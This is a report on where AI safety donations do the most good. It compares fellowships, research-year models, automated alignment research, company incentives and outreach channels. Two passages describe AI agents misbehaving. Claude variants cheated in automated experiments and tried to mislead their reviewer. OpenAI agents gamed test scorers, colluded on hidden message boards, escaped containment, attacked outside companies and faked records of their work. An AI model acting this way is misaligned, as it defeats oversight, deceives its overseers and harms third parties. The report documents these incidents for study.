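| Independent researcher | about $80,000 a year (2024) | 15 months | Arb Research |
| Upskilling grant | about $53,000 a year (2024) | 23 months | Arb Research |
| Additional MATS fellow | $40,800 (2025) | 2 fellows | Kidd |
| New researcher through AI Safety Camp | $12,000–30,000 (2024) | 3 to 8 people | Arb Research |

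Computing now makes up more of the cost of a fellow. In summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing for 12 weeks. For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of computing on technical projects, which over 12 weeks comes to roughly $17,500 for the stipend and up to $44,000 for computing. If a fellow used the full allowance, computing alone would cost more than the $40,800 that Kidd quoted for everything.

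### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that measure student courses, prizes and workshops in the same unit, the quality-adjusted research year. This is a year of full-time work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. It must also be done now, because later research counts for less.

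The calculation starts with how many people a budget can support and what jobs they are likely to get. A professor's year counts as ten scientist-years, and a year of an engineer's or PhD student's work counts as a tenth of one. The remaining inputs adjust for the person's ability and for how their work changes over time:

research years per person = job weight × ability × sum over the career of (time on research × relevance × productivity × chance of staying in AI × time discount)

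The Center estimated this total with and without the programme, then divided the difference by the cost. Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and those who do would work from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, none would do anything relevant to safety. Each student therefore adds an average of 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. The group adds 11.6, or 58 research years per $1 million.

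That example has no time discount. In the full models, research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. At that rate, if the work starts in two years' time, the 58 research years that $1 million buys are worth about 2.9 years of work done now.

The Center chose a 20% annual discount rate because young research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early can influence a field's direction much more than those who join late. Others think the most useful safety work will need more advanced models than exist today. The choice of rate matters most when a donor compares students with working researchers. At the Center's rate, one research year now is worth six research years eight years from now, about when a student two years from graduating would finish a PhD. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a year now would be worth only 0.23 of a year then.

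The main results were:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
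| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The Center estimated that paying a talented scientist $500,000 for a year would produce 84 research years, or 170 per $1 million. The total is so high because the Center assumed the scientist had ten times the average ability and would move from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A $5,200 social event supposedly achieves almost twice as much as that scientist. This is hard to believe, and it shows how much the results depend on guesses about whether an evening of conversation changes what people work on.

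Relevance has the largest effect on the estimates. The Center also modelled an imaginary prize that resembled the Trojan Detection Challenge but had $15,000 less in awards and a more relevant topic. It was estimated to produce 490 research years, compared with 26 for the real one. The Center says two plausible views about relevance can change the estimate of a programme's final impact a thousandfold. Most of the inputs were quick first guesses by its staff and the practitioners they consulted.

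The table gives average returns, but the workshop figures also allow an estimate of the marginal return. The Center modelled a version with $75,000 less in awards, which would cost $35,000 and produce 250 research years. The extra $75,000 therefore bought 110 research years, or about 1,470 per $1 million. A donor who used the workshop's average of 3,300 per $1 million would overestimate the effect of more prize money by more than a factor of two.

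Donors can't use the models to compare research with outreach, because the models give work by politicians and lobbyists a value of zero. The Center suggested that a donor could set a fixed exchange rate between research years and other goods, but it didn't propose a rate.

The later evaluations by Arb Research and MATS count simpler things, such as new researchers, papers and jobs. Converting Arb Research's figure into quality-adjusted years requires inventing a number for how many each new researcher will produce. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten, the camp produces 333 per $1 million, about the same as undergraduate stipends. But at a 20% discount, an average scientist who starts today and works on adversarial robustness for a whole career produces fewer than five, so ten would require unusual ability or an unusually relevant topic.

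### Are people or money scarce?

The number of applicants seems to show that the field isn't talent-constrained. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. About a quarter of the applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Support jobs are even more competitive, and Kidd reports that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations roles.

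The answer depends, though, on how good the best of MATS's rejected applicants are. A low acceptance rate doesn't show this, because most of them might be unsuitable. MATS compared the applications of people it had admitted with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three rounds, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. Selection this imprecise probably turns away some people who would have done as well as those admitted. This evidence is indirect, since nobody rated the applicants who never took part.

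Donors also disagree about how much quality falls as a programme grows. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one reader argued that the marginal MATS scholar must usually be the worst one admitted. Another replied that selectors can't rank people by ability and admit them one at a time as the budget allows. The MATS ratings give the reply some support, since the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, but mentors may be judging fellows against others in the same group.

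Mentors look less scarce than they used to. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 scholars. It now has about 100 for roughly 120 fellows. But each mentor may not be able to take more people, since many have demanding jobs at AI companies.

A lack of money may also have held back good work, including at Forethought and the large fund that Zvi Mowshowitz advised. In an earlier appeal, EA Funds sought $3.84 million for the Long-Term Future Fund over six months, on top of the about $720,000 it expected the fund to have.

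By August 2026, EA Funds had announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that this fund would close with about $3.7 million still to distribute. The fund's outgoing lead wrote that other grantmakers now run large programmes in technical safety and career changes. Its managers had other work they valued more, and they spent a disproportionate amount of time on legally complicated grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies. The unspent money therefore doesn't prove that good applicants had run out.

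The MATS waiting list is further evidence of this. At $40,800 each, places for all 63 people would have cost about $2.6 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone. A shortage of total funding therefore did not keep them out. Either MATS lacked mentors and staff for them, funders doubted that they were good enough, or nobody arranged the grant in time.

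The last possibility concerns grantmakers, and informed people disagree about what limits them. Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff time. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead doubts that evaluation time is the largest bottleneck. He thinks the field more often fails to notice an underrated idea and act on it quickly, and that full-time grantmakers rarely have the deep knowledge needed to back an idea others overlook.

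EA Funds argues that AI safety is short of organisations more than anything else. Many fellowships and courses prepare people for research, but fewer groups can hire them, and good founders are hard to find. EA Funds had a reason to say this, because it was raising money for a fund that helps new projects start. But its argument fits the evidence better than a general shortage of talent does, since training programmes have many applicants while experienced researchers command very high salaries. If EA Funds is right, another training place does less good when there are too few jobs for the people trained.

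Small donors are losing some of the funds that chose projects for them. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that both of the funds it had relied on in this area, the Long-Term Future Fund and one run by Longview, are closing. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, but Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the organization hasn't evaluated it yet. Another new platform, Lightcone Commons, expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and accepts applications from individuals. A donor can add $100,000 to that, but the result will depend more on the platform's evaluators than on the extra money.

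### What automation does to the price

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems did some of the work that donors usually pay people to do. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on fixing ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests).

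Five copies worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark score did not improve. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

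In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude found methods that worked for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The methods also improved results on a benchmark Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. On all seven failures, Claude's best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

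Anthropic warns that this isn't a direct comparison. The people each submitted one idea and couldn't test or improve it, whereas Claude could learn from every attempt. Claude's figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead comes from luck in the scoring. The size of the lead also depends on whether you compare averages or best methods. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

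Chen and colleagues put an automated researcher at about $4 an hour and a human one at $150, but the $4 covers only the use of the Claude model, so the full difference in cost is smaller. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment that cost $22 an hour, including the training of the models under study. Claude worked for 800 hours, at a total cost of about $18,000, on ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. It recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days.

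If the $22 rate also applied to the August experiment, five copies working for 48 hours would cost about $5,300. The human ideas cost at most $1,200 each, or about $5,100 for each failure they covered. A full automated run would therefore cost about as much as the people did, but it would have passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours, at a cost of about $700. Neither figure includes the time of the people who designed the experiment and checked the benchmarks.

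The human ideas didn't help Claude either, which did about as well in thirty runs that started from one of them as in thirty where it chose its own direction. Claude could draw on the published literature in all sixty runs, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the human research it had read. But it does suggest that paying someone for one more idea about a well-studied failure may add little.

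In another test, closer to the work of an AI company, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been optimising for the same audit, so the result may overstate how well its method would work elsewhere.

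### Should the next research dollar buy computing?

With $100,000, a funder could buy about 4,500 hours of automated research at $22 an hour, or about 15 months of one independent researcher's time. For problems with good tests, the automated work now looks like the better purchase. That advantage may not last, because each automated run stops after two days or when progress levels off, and spending more on computing for the same problem beyond that point achieves little.

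Many important problems have no good test. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. Some dangerous failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, which leaves an automated researcher with nothing to optimise. Other failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt far more expensive than a half-hour training run.

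Automated researchers also need supervision. A monitoring system found that 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, involved cheating. In most of these cases, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues think that future systems may be better at hiding such behaviour.

Cheap experiments therefore make some human work more valuable. When Claude optimised for only one benchmark, its improvements didn't generalise, so each failure needs several good tests, which someone has to build and check. A researcher who creates a sound measure of a neglected failure now makes it possible to try hundreds of fixes cheaply. Researchers' time hasn't become cheaper, but it may achieve more if they spend it on measurement.

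Whether a donor should fund computing or people depends on what the group lacks. A group with reliable tests and a queue of experiments can use money for computing immediately, while one still working out how to detect a failure needs people first. AI companies already have large amounts of computing and a commercial reason to fix sycophancy and jailbreaks, so donations for computing probably add more on problems the companies have less reason to study.

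## Would the research have happened without the donor?

AI companies would pay for some safety research even without donors, because accidents damage their brands and can lead to lawsuits. Donations for that kind of research may mostly save the companies money. Donations probably achieve more when they fund work with no commercial use, or findings that a company would rather not publish. According to an argument from September 2026, even safety work that companies would not have funded may add little in the end, because preventing incidents removes the reason for other people's efforts.

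### What companies would pay for anyway

The argument assumes that safety work earns a company money by protecting its brand and preventing lawsuits and regulation, but that each extra dollar earns less than the one before. A profit-maximizing company would therefore spend on safety until the last dollar earned only as much as a dollar spent on making models more capable.

Suppose an extra dollar spent on capabilities earns $2, and the return on safety follows this rule:

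return on an extra safety dollar = $200 million ÷ total spending on safety work the company can use

The company stops spending when the total reaches $100 million, because the return has fallen to $2. If donors pay for $10 million of the same work and publish the results, the company needs to spend only $90 million. The total is still $100 million, but the company has $10 million more for capabilities. If several companies use the published results, each saves money.

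The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The donated work has to be a close substitute for the company's own, the company has to notice it and cut its budget in response, and donors have to spend less than the company's target. A company short of good researchers might want to spend $100 million but manage only $80 million, in which case outside work would fill the gap. If donors spent $120 million against a $100 million target, the company would cut its own spending to zero and the last $20 million would add to the total.

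Companies can afford to fund the research that donors now pay for. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of this goes to training models and running them for customers, so the figure doesn't show what Anthropic spends on safety. But if 5% went to safety work, that would be about $450 million in six months, close to half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to technical safety and related work in the whole year.

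*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work has both commercial and safety value. It suggests that governments and others acting in the public interest should support the kind that reduces accidents or misuse. But companies also want to avoid accidents that customers and courts can see, so this criterion rules out less work than it seems to. A donor could ask whether the failure a project aims to prevent would cost a company money in the next few years. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice would, but a flaw that appears only in systems far more capable than today's probably wouldn't, so companies have little commercial reason to work on it now.

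Researchers who care about safety may look for problems that colleagues with a target to meet would ignore, so hiring such researchers could improve a company's safety work even if the posts would exist anyway. This is mainly a reason for such people to take the jobs, and it supports a donation only when the money brings in people the company wouldn't otherwise have found, as a training programme might.

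### How preventing incidents could reduce later effort

A serious incident can change how much a company wants to spend. If it raised the $200 million in the formula to $300 million, the company would aim for $150 million of safety work, an increase of $50 million. The second part of the argument is that warning signs raise concern, which leads to more safety work, which prevents further warning signs. Concern then fades, and some of the safety work stops. Donors who prevent visible incidents may therefore only replace work that those incidents would have caused.

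How much they replace depends on how companies respond. In an invented example:

visible incidents per year = 15 − (total safety spending in $ millions ÷ 20)

Each year companies spend $10 million for every incident they saw the year before. Without donors, their spending settles at $100 million a year, with ten incidents. Donors then add $30 million a year. Incidents fall to 8.5 in the first year, and companies respond by cutting their spending to $85 million. After some smaller adjustments, they settle at $90 million, with nine incidents a year. Total spending is then $120 million a year, so the donors' $30 million has raised it by $20 million.

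The result is worse if companies tolerate ten incidents a year and keep cutting their own spending while the number is below that. They stop cutting at $70 million, which brings total spending back to $100 million, so the donors have added nothing. The claim that donated work changes nothing in the long run is therefore true only if companies and governments aim for a particular number of incidents. If they only react to each incident, part of the donation still adds to total spending.

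This process can settle at far too little effort, because people respond to the incidents they see. A model that behaves well only while people are watching it would cause few visible incidents but might still be very dangerous. The argument therefore does not apply to research that has little effect on visible incidents, such as ambitious methods for aligning future systems or ways to check that countries comply with a treaty. It also supports policy advocacy, so that somebody has a plan ready when the next incident alarms politicians.

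In a more extreme version of this argument, some safety work is slightly harmful. If AI systems will eventually be able to take over, and safety will be inadequate by then, a large but containable incident beforehand might persuade governments to agree a treaty, and safety work that prevented the incident would remove that chance. This argument requires confidence that the incident would stay containable and that governments would respond well. It also assumes that less safety work would lead to one large incident, when it might instead lead to several small early ones that prompt enough effort to prevent the large one.

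Advocacy has a similar problem, because AI companies can respond to a campaign with more lobbying. The September argument is that campaigners would probably keep an advantage even so, because the public distrusts technology companies and the companies would have to spend money to match each campaign. That may be right, but it is a political judgement that doesn't follow from the thermostat model. A donor who lowers their estimate of research's value to account for the companies' reaction should do the same for advocacy.

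### Would companies take more risks?

Companies might also respond to safety work by building more dangerous systems, as drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes. *Notes on risk compensation* models a laboratory that decides how capable a system to build given the safety work it expects outsiders to do. More safety work makes a given system less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it also makes a more capable system worth the risk. Depending on the assumptions, the laboratory's choice can cancel some or all of the benefit, or leave everyone in more danger than they would be without the safety work.

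A reader replying to *Notes on risk compensation* objected that better safeguards can make companies go faster only if safety concerns are holding them back. If companies are already going as fast as they can, safety work is a straightforward gain. The reader saw no such restraint at the time.

Anthropic has since delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. Better security would presumably have shortened the delay, which would fit the model. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as showing that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. Occasional delays like this leave limited room for risk compensation. There would be more room if campaigns or laws made companies wait for proof of safety, though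 new research would then also be what allowed them to continue.

### What happens while everyone is adjusting

The thermostat argument is about where effort settles in the long run, but the period before that can matter more. In the invented example, donors prevent 1.5 incidents in their first year, even in the version where their money eventually adds nothing. If one of those incidents would have done irreversible harm, no later increase in effort could make up for it. Ordinary incidents also hurt people, so preventing one does some good regardless of what companies spend the following year.

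Adjustment can also be slow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models and data. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that agents used a secret message board through May and June to swap ideas for cheating on tests, and that staff didn't notice for weeks. Staff cleaned up the system after finding that agents had escaped from their test environment, but the agents escaped again two days later, unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they had attacked another company.

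The early warning signs did not prompt enough effort in time, partly because nobody noticed some of them. If researchers had found the problem in May, they would have prevented harm that OpenAI's later effort could not undo. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an embarrassment and still missed the problem, which suggests that commercial incentives are a poor guide to what a company will do. Some research that seems likely to happen without a donor may therefore not get done.

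### The independent investigations of the breach

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that studies what advanced AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that required them to break into programs through a specified weakness. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into that way.

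OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found a message board that one agent had set up in a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

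The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

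They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes they noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The finding is useful to anyone who plans to supervise AI systems by reading their transcripts.

Some account of the breach would have appeared without the independent report, because OpenAI also investigated it and hired advisers including CrowdStrike, a commercial cybersecurity company. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day as the independent one, which ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI could pay for technical help, but not for an independent judgement of the breach.

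OpenAI still kept a good deal of control over the investigation. The investigators had seven agreed questions to answer and concentrated on the week from July 7 to July 13. The agreement didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would be effective. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed some information about how it had trained the main model. The investigators couldn't run that model themselves.

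There was so much material that the team relied heavily on AI to analyse it, which caused another problem. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Greenblatt half-jokingly calls the work a "slop-vestigation" for this reason. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

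Stan says Redwood's $36 million from Coefficient Giving paid for the investigation. In a sense it did, since Redwood needed staff whom OpenAI would admit and outsiders would believe. But this is the average effect of past donations, not the effect of an extra one. The investigation itself took three people six days on site, and OpenAI supplied the computing, which would have cost about $400,000. Access now seems to limit this kind of work more than money does, since another $100,000 would not have made OpenAI answer more than seven questions.

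Some useful investigations needed no access. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, searched the open web for traces of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers, which OpenAI's agents had used as another message board. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reported that other researchers then found nearly 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites.

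The September argument is weakest against this sort of work. OpenAI already had the information about the German site, but it might not have published it, because companies have a reason to keep such things quiet. Exposing hidden incidents also makes warning signs more visible, which should increase the effort that companies and governments make later, whereas preventing incidents may reduce it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

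### Do companies use outside research?

Companies are most likely to use the research they were most likely to do themselves. For a donor, both probabilities matter:

share of a result's value that the donor adds = chance a company uses it × chance nobody else would have produced it in time

To use invented numbers, a method that makes chatbots more reliable might have an 80% chance of being used but only a 10% chance of depending on the donor's money, so the donor adds 8% of its value. An expensive safeguard against a failure that customers never see might have a 15% chance of being used and a 90% chance of depending on the donor's money, so the donor adds 13.5% of its value. If a law raised the safeguard's chance of being used to 50%, the donor would add 45%. Research that companies don't want can therefore still be the better use of the donor's money, and its value depends heavily on regulation.

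The breach offers some evidence that companies use outsiders' work. OpenAI says that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its own analysis. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Mowshowitz expects it to do so even if its rivals don't slow down. Both companies are accepting outside scrutiny, though, which burdens them much less than adopting a safeguard that makes a product slower or more expensive. Cotra told Axios that companies, researchers and governments need to create minimum standards together. Such standards would give companies a reason to use methods that aren't profitable.

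### Does safety research make AI more capable?

Training from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that also advanced the technology. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, developed an influential version in 2017. OpenAI later used the approach to build ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money into AI. Critics conclude that the research shortened the time available to solve harder safety problems.

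Its defenders can reply that companies wanted models that follow instructions and would have found something similar before long, and that the method gave researchers a practical way to influence how models behave. However, the method has a weakness as a safety technique because it rewards answers that people like, even if they are false.

Suppose a project puts safety research a month ahead but brings dangerous systems a week closer, for a net gain of about three weeks. If a company would have made the same discovery soon afterwards, the project caused little of either change. The same estimate of what would have happened anyway has to apply to both the benefit and the harm. Defenders of a project sometimes count the whole safety benefit and excuse the side effects as inevitable, and critics can make the opposite mistake.

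It can be hard to tell from test scores whether AI models have become safer or only more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models on common safety benchmarks and finds that many of the scores rise closely with general capability. A company could improve such a score by building a more capable model, without doing any safety research. The correlation doesn't prove that work on these benchmarks speeds up AI, since general ability may simply improve safety scores too. But a donor should give a research group little credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

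A benchmark that correlates weakly with general ability may still measure something unimportant. Better evidence would be a method that improves safety on an important problem without changing the model's general ability.

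## How much attention does a dollar of outreach buy?

By one estimate, good YouTube channels about AI safety get 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes of viewing for each dollar spent. Ordinary advertising gets about 8 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. The channels that succeeded probably beat advertising, but creators have argued that some of the figures are off by a factor of ten or more. A few hits account for much of the viewing, so the next dollar will usually buy less than the average dollar did.

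### The quality-adjusted viewer minute

Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), wanted a unit that would let donors compare videos in the way that health charities compare years of healthy life. They proposed this one:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three factors are weights that the donor chooses. A random person in the world has an audience weight of 1, and someone richer, more influential or about to choose a career has a higher one. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10.

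Fidelity is how well a minute of a video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of a video by Robert Miles, who has made explanatory videos about AI safety for about ten years. A video has a fidelity of 0.5 if a donor would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles's videos.

Alignment is a score from −1 to 1 for how closely a message matches the one the donor most wants people to hear. A donor who mainly wants viewers to take up AI safety careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would score a video about pausing at 0.5.

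Dividing the total by the cost gives minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen counted creators' time at a market salary even if nobody had paid them, because otherwise a creator could raise the score by going without pay for a few months. They also subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors from the cost. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so its net cost was $250,000, which triples its score. A channel that covered all its costs would have an infinite score but would not need a donation.

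### Results by channel

Abramovitch used a script to collect views and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that viewers watched a third of each video unless the creator sent better data. In the comments on the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Michael Dickens recalculated the ranking from the spreadsheet. The view figures below are his. The minutes are not weighted for quality and are mostly derived from his scores, so they are approximate.

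| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species | 35 | 330 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 230 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 160 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 130 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | 7 | 55 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 28 |
| Michael Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 18 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 18 |

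The quality weights change the ranking considerably. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos, which cost $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience weight is 12 and his other two weights are 1, so his score is 31.6 × 12 = 379. Without the weights, he ranks seventh of the ten, with less than a tenth as many minutes per dollar as AI in Context.

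Miles thought even 379 was far too low. His channel's records showed 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a larger computer science channel. He also believed he had received only about $300,000 in grants. With all his changes, the score would be about 5,700. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. If the cost stays at $1 million and Computerphile doesn't count, the score is 557. That seems closer to what a donor could buy, since the Computerphile minutes depended on an audience that someone else had built.

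### The comparison with advertising

Abramovitch and Chen compared the channels with three simple ways to buy attention:

- Paying people the world's average income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar.
- Promoting a video on YouTube costs about $0.03 for a view of 15 seconds, or $0.12 a minute, which is about 8 minutes per dollar.
- A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement cost $8 million in 2025 and reached 120 million people, for 60 million minutes, or 7.5 per dollar.

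None of these figures includes the cost of making the video. They also aren't weighted for quality, so comparing them with the channels' 150 to 300 exaggerates the channels' advantage. Without weights, the ten channels average about 135 minutes per dollar, and half get fewer than 60. The lowest gets 18, which is still about twice as much as advertising.

Abramovitch and Chen gave the Super Bowl audience a weight of 3 because most of it is American, and rounded the result to 24 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. But when Abramovitch defended his weights in the comments, he suggested income as a rough guide. That would give the average American a weight of about 7 and raise the Super Bowl figure to about 53. A donor could also aim YouTube advertisements at the computer science students whom Miles reaches. If those viewers also had a weight of 12, the advertisements would get about 100 quality-adjusted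 minutes per dollar before any deduction for fidelity. That deduction might be large, since few people can learn much about AI risk in 15 seconds.

Some channels get some of their views from advertising. Trazzi pointed out that one sign of paid views is a low number of likes relative to views, such as 50 likes on 20,000 views, and that several podcasts in the study showed this pattern. Abramovitch didn't see a problem, because the money spent on promotion already counts as a cost. But the estimate of minutes watched can still be wrong, because someone who sees 15 seconds of a two-hour podcast as an advertisement has not watched a third of it.

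### How much the corrections matter

The largest correction came from Trazzi, whose TikTok clips had a score of 18. He said the estimate of viewing time was too low by a factor of ten and the cost should be $8,000 instead of $24,000, which raised the score to 389. He called both scores quality-adjusted, but they seem to be raw minutes per dollar, because he later compared the 18 with a raw figure of 160. He got 160 by dividing 4.15 million minutes by $26,000, the cost Abramovitch insisted on after counting 13 weeks of work at $2,000 a week.

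Abramovitch and Trazzi still disagree about the clips' quality. Abramovitch gave them an overall weight of 0.1, partly because he thought excerpts from other people's podcasts conveyed little. Trazzi argued for 1.0, since his most popular clips last two to four minutes and most of his viewers are over 35. After the data correction, the clips get 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's weight, which is worse than the Super Bowl spot, and 160 with Trazzi's, which is as good as the channels Abramovitch recommends.

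The estimates for podcasts may be too high. People watched an average of 12% of the length of Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, so the assumed 33% would overstate the minutes almost threefold. He also noticed that the figure for the Future of Life Institute podcast included all 17 million views on the institute's channel. The podcast itself had about 1 million, which would reduce its views per dollar from 35 to about 2. Abramovitch agreed that this estimate was very uncertain.

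Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, looked less cost-effective after a correction to its costs. Abramovitch had used public grants to estimate its funding at about $3.5 million, but the channel told him that it had spent nearly $4.4 million.

Miles's audience weight came from an informal survey. Over three days, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch met most of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a regular social evening. Trazzi objected that Miles had for years been almost the only person making such videos, so people would think of him first whatever his audience was like. If Miles had the same weight as Rational Animations, 4, his score would fall from 379 to 126.

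Even if people agreed about the audience, they would still have to choose a baseline. Chen suspected that comparing viewers with a random person inflated every score, and suggested using a random American or a random video watcher instead. If an average American counts as 1 and is worth seven people at the world average, the range of 150 to 300 falls to about 21 to 43. The ranking stays the same, but the scores compare much less favorably with unweighted advertising. Chen was more confident in the ranking than in the value of a quality-adjusted minute.

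### Are minutes the right thing to count?

The formula counts an hour watched by one person the same as a minute watched by 60 people. Dickens thought this overrated long videos, because a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first, although they were near the bottom by minutes. A ranking by the geometric mean of views and minutes put AI in Context first and the clips fifth.

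Another reader preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but he would take 5 or 6 million people watching an hour over the 100 million. This implies he values an hour 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, although it is 30 times as long. Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the minutes, which would make the hour worth about six times as much.

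Sponsors' prices are closer to Abramovitch's view. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, said a short video earns 10 to 100 times less per view than a long one because its creators have little influence over what their audience does. If a short view lasts 30 seconds and a long one 10 minutes, paying by the minute would make the ratio 20. But sponsors want customers, and a campaign that only aims to make people aware of AI risk might get more from the short video. One reader preferred 20 million views of 25 seconds to 500,000 half-hour views, though the latter add up to nearly twice as many minutes. He expected the short clips to reach people who had never heard of the issue, and to lead TikTok to show them more videos about it.

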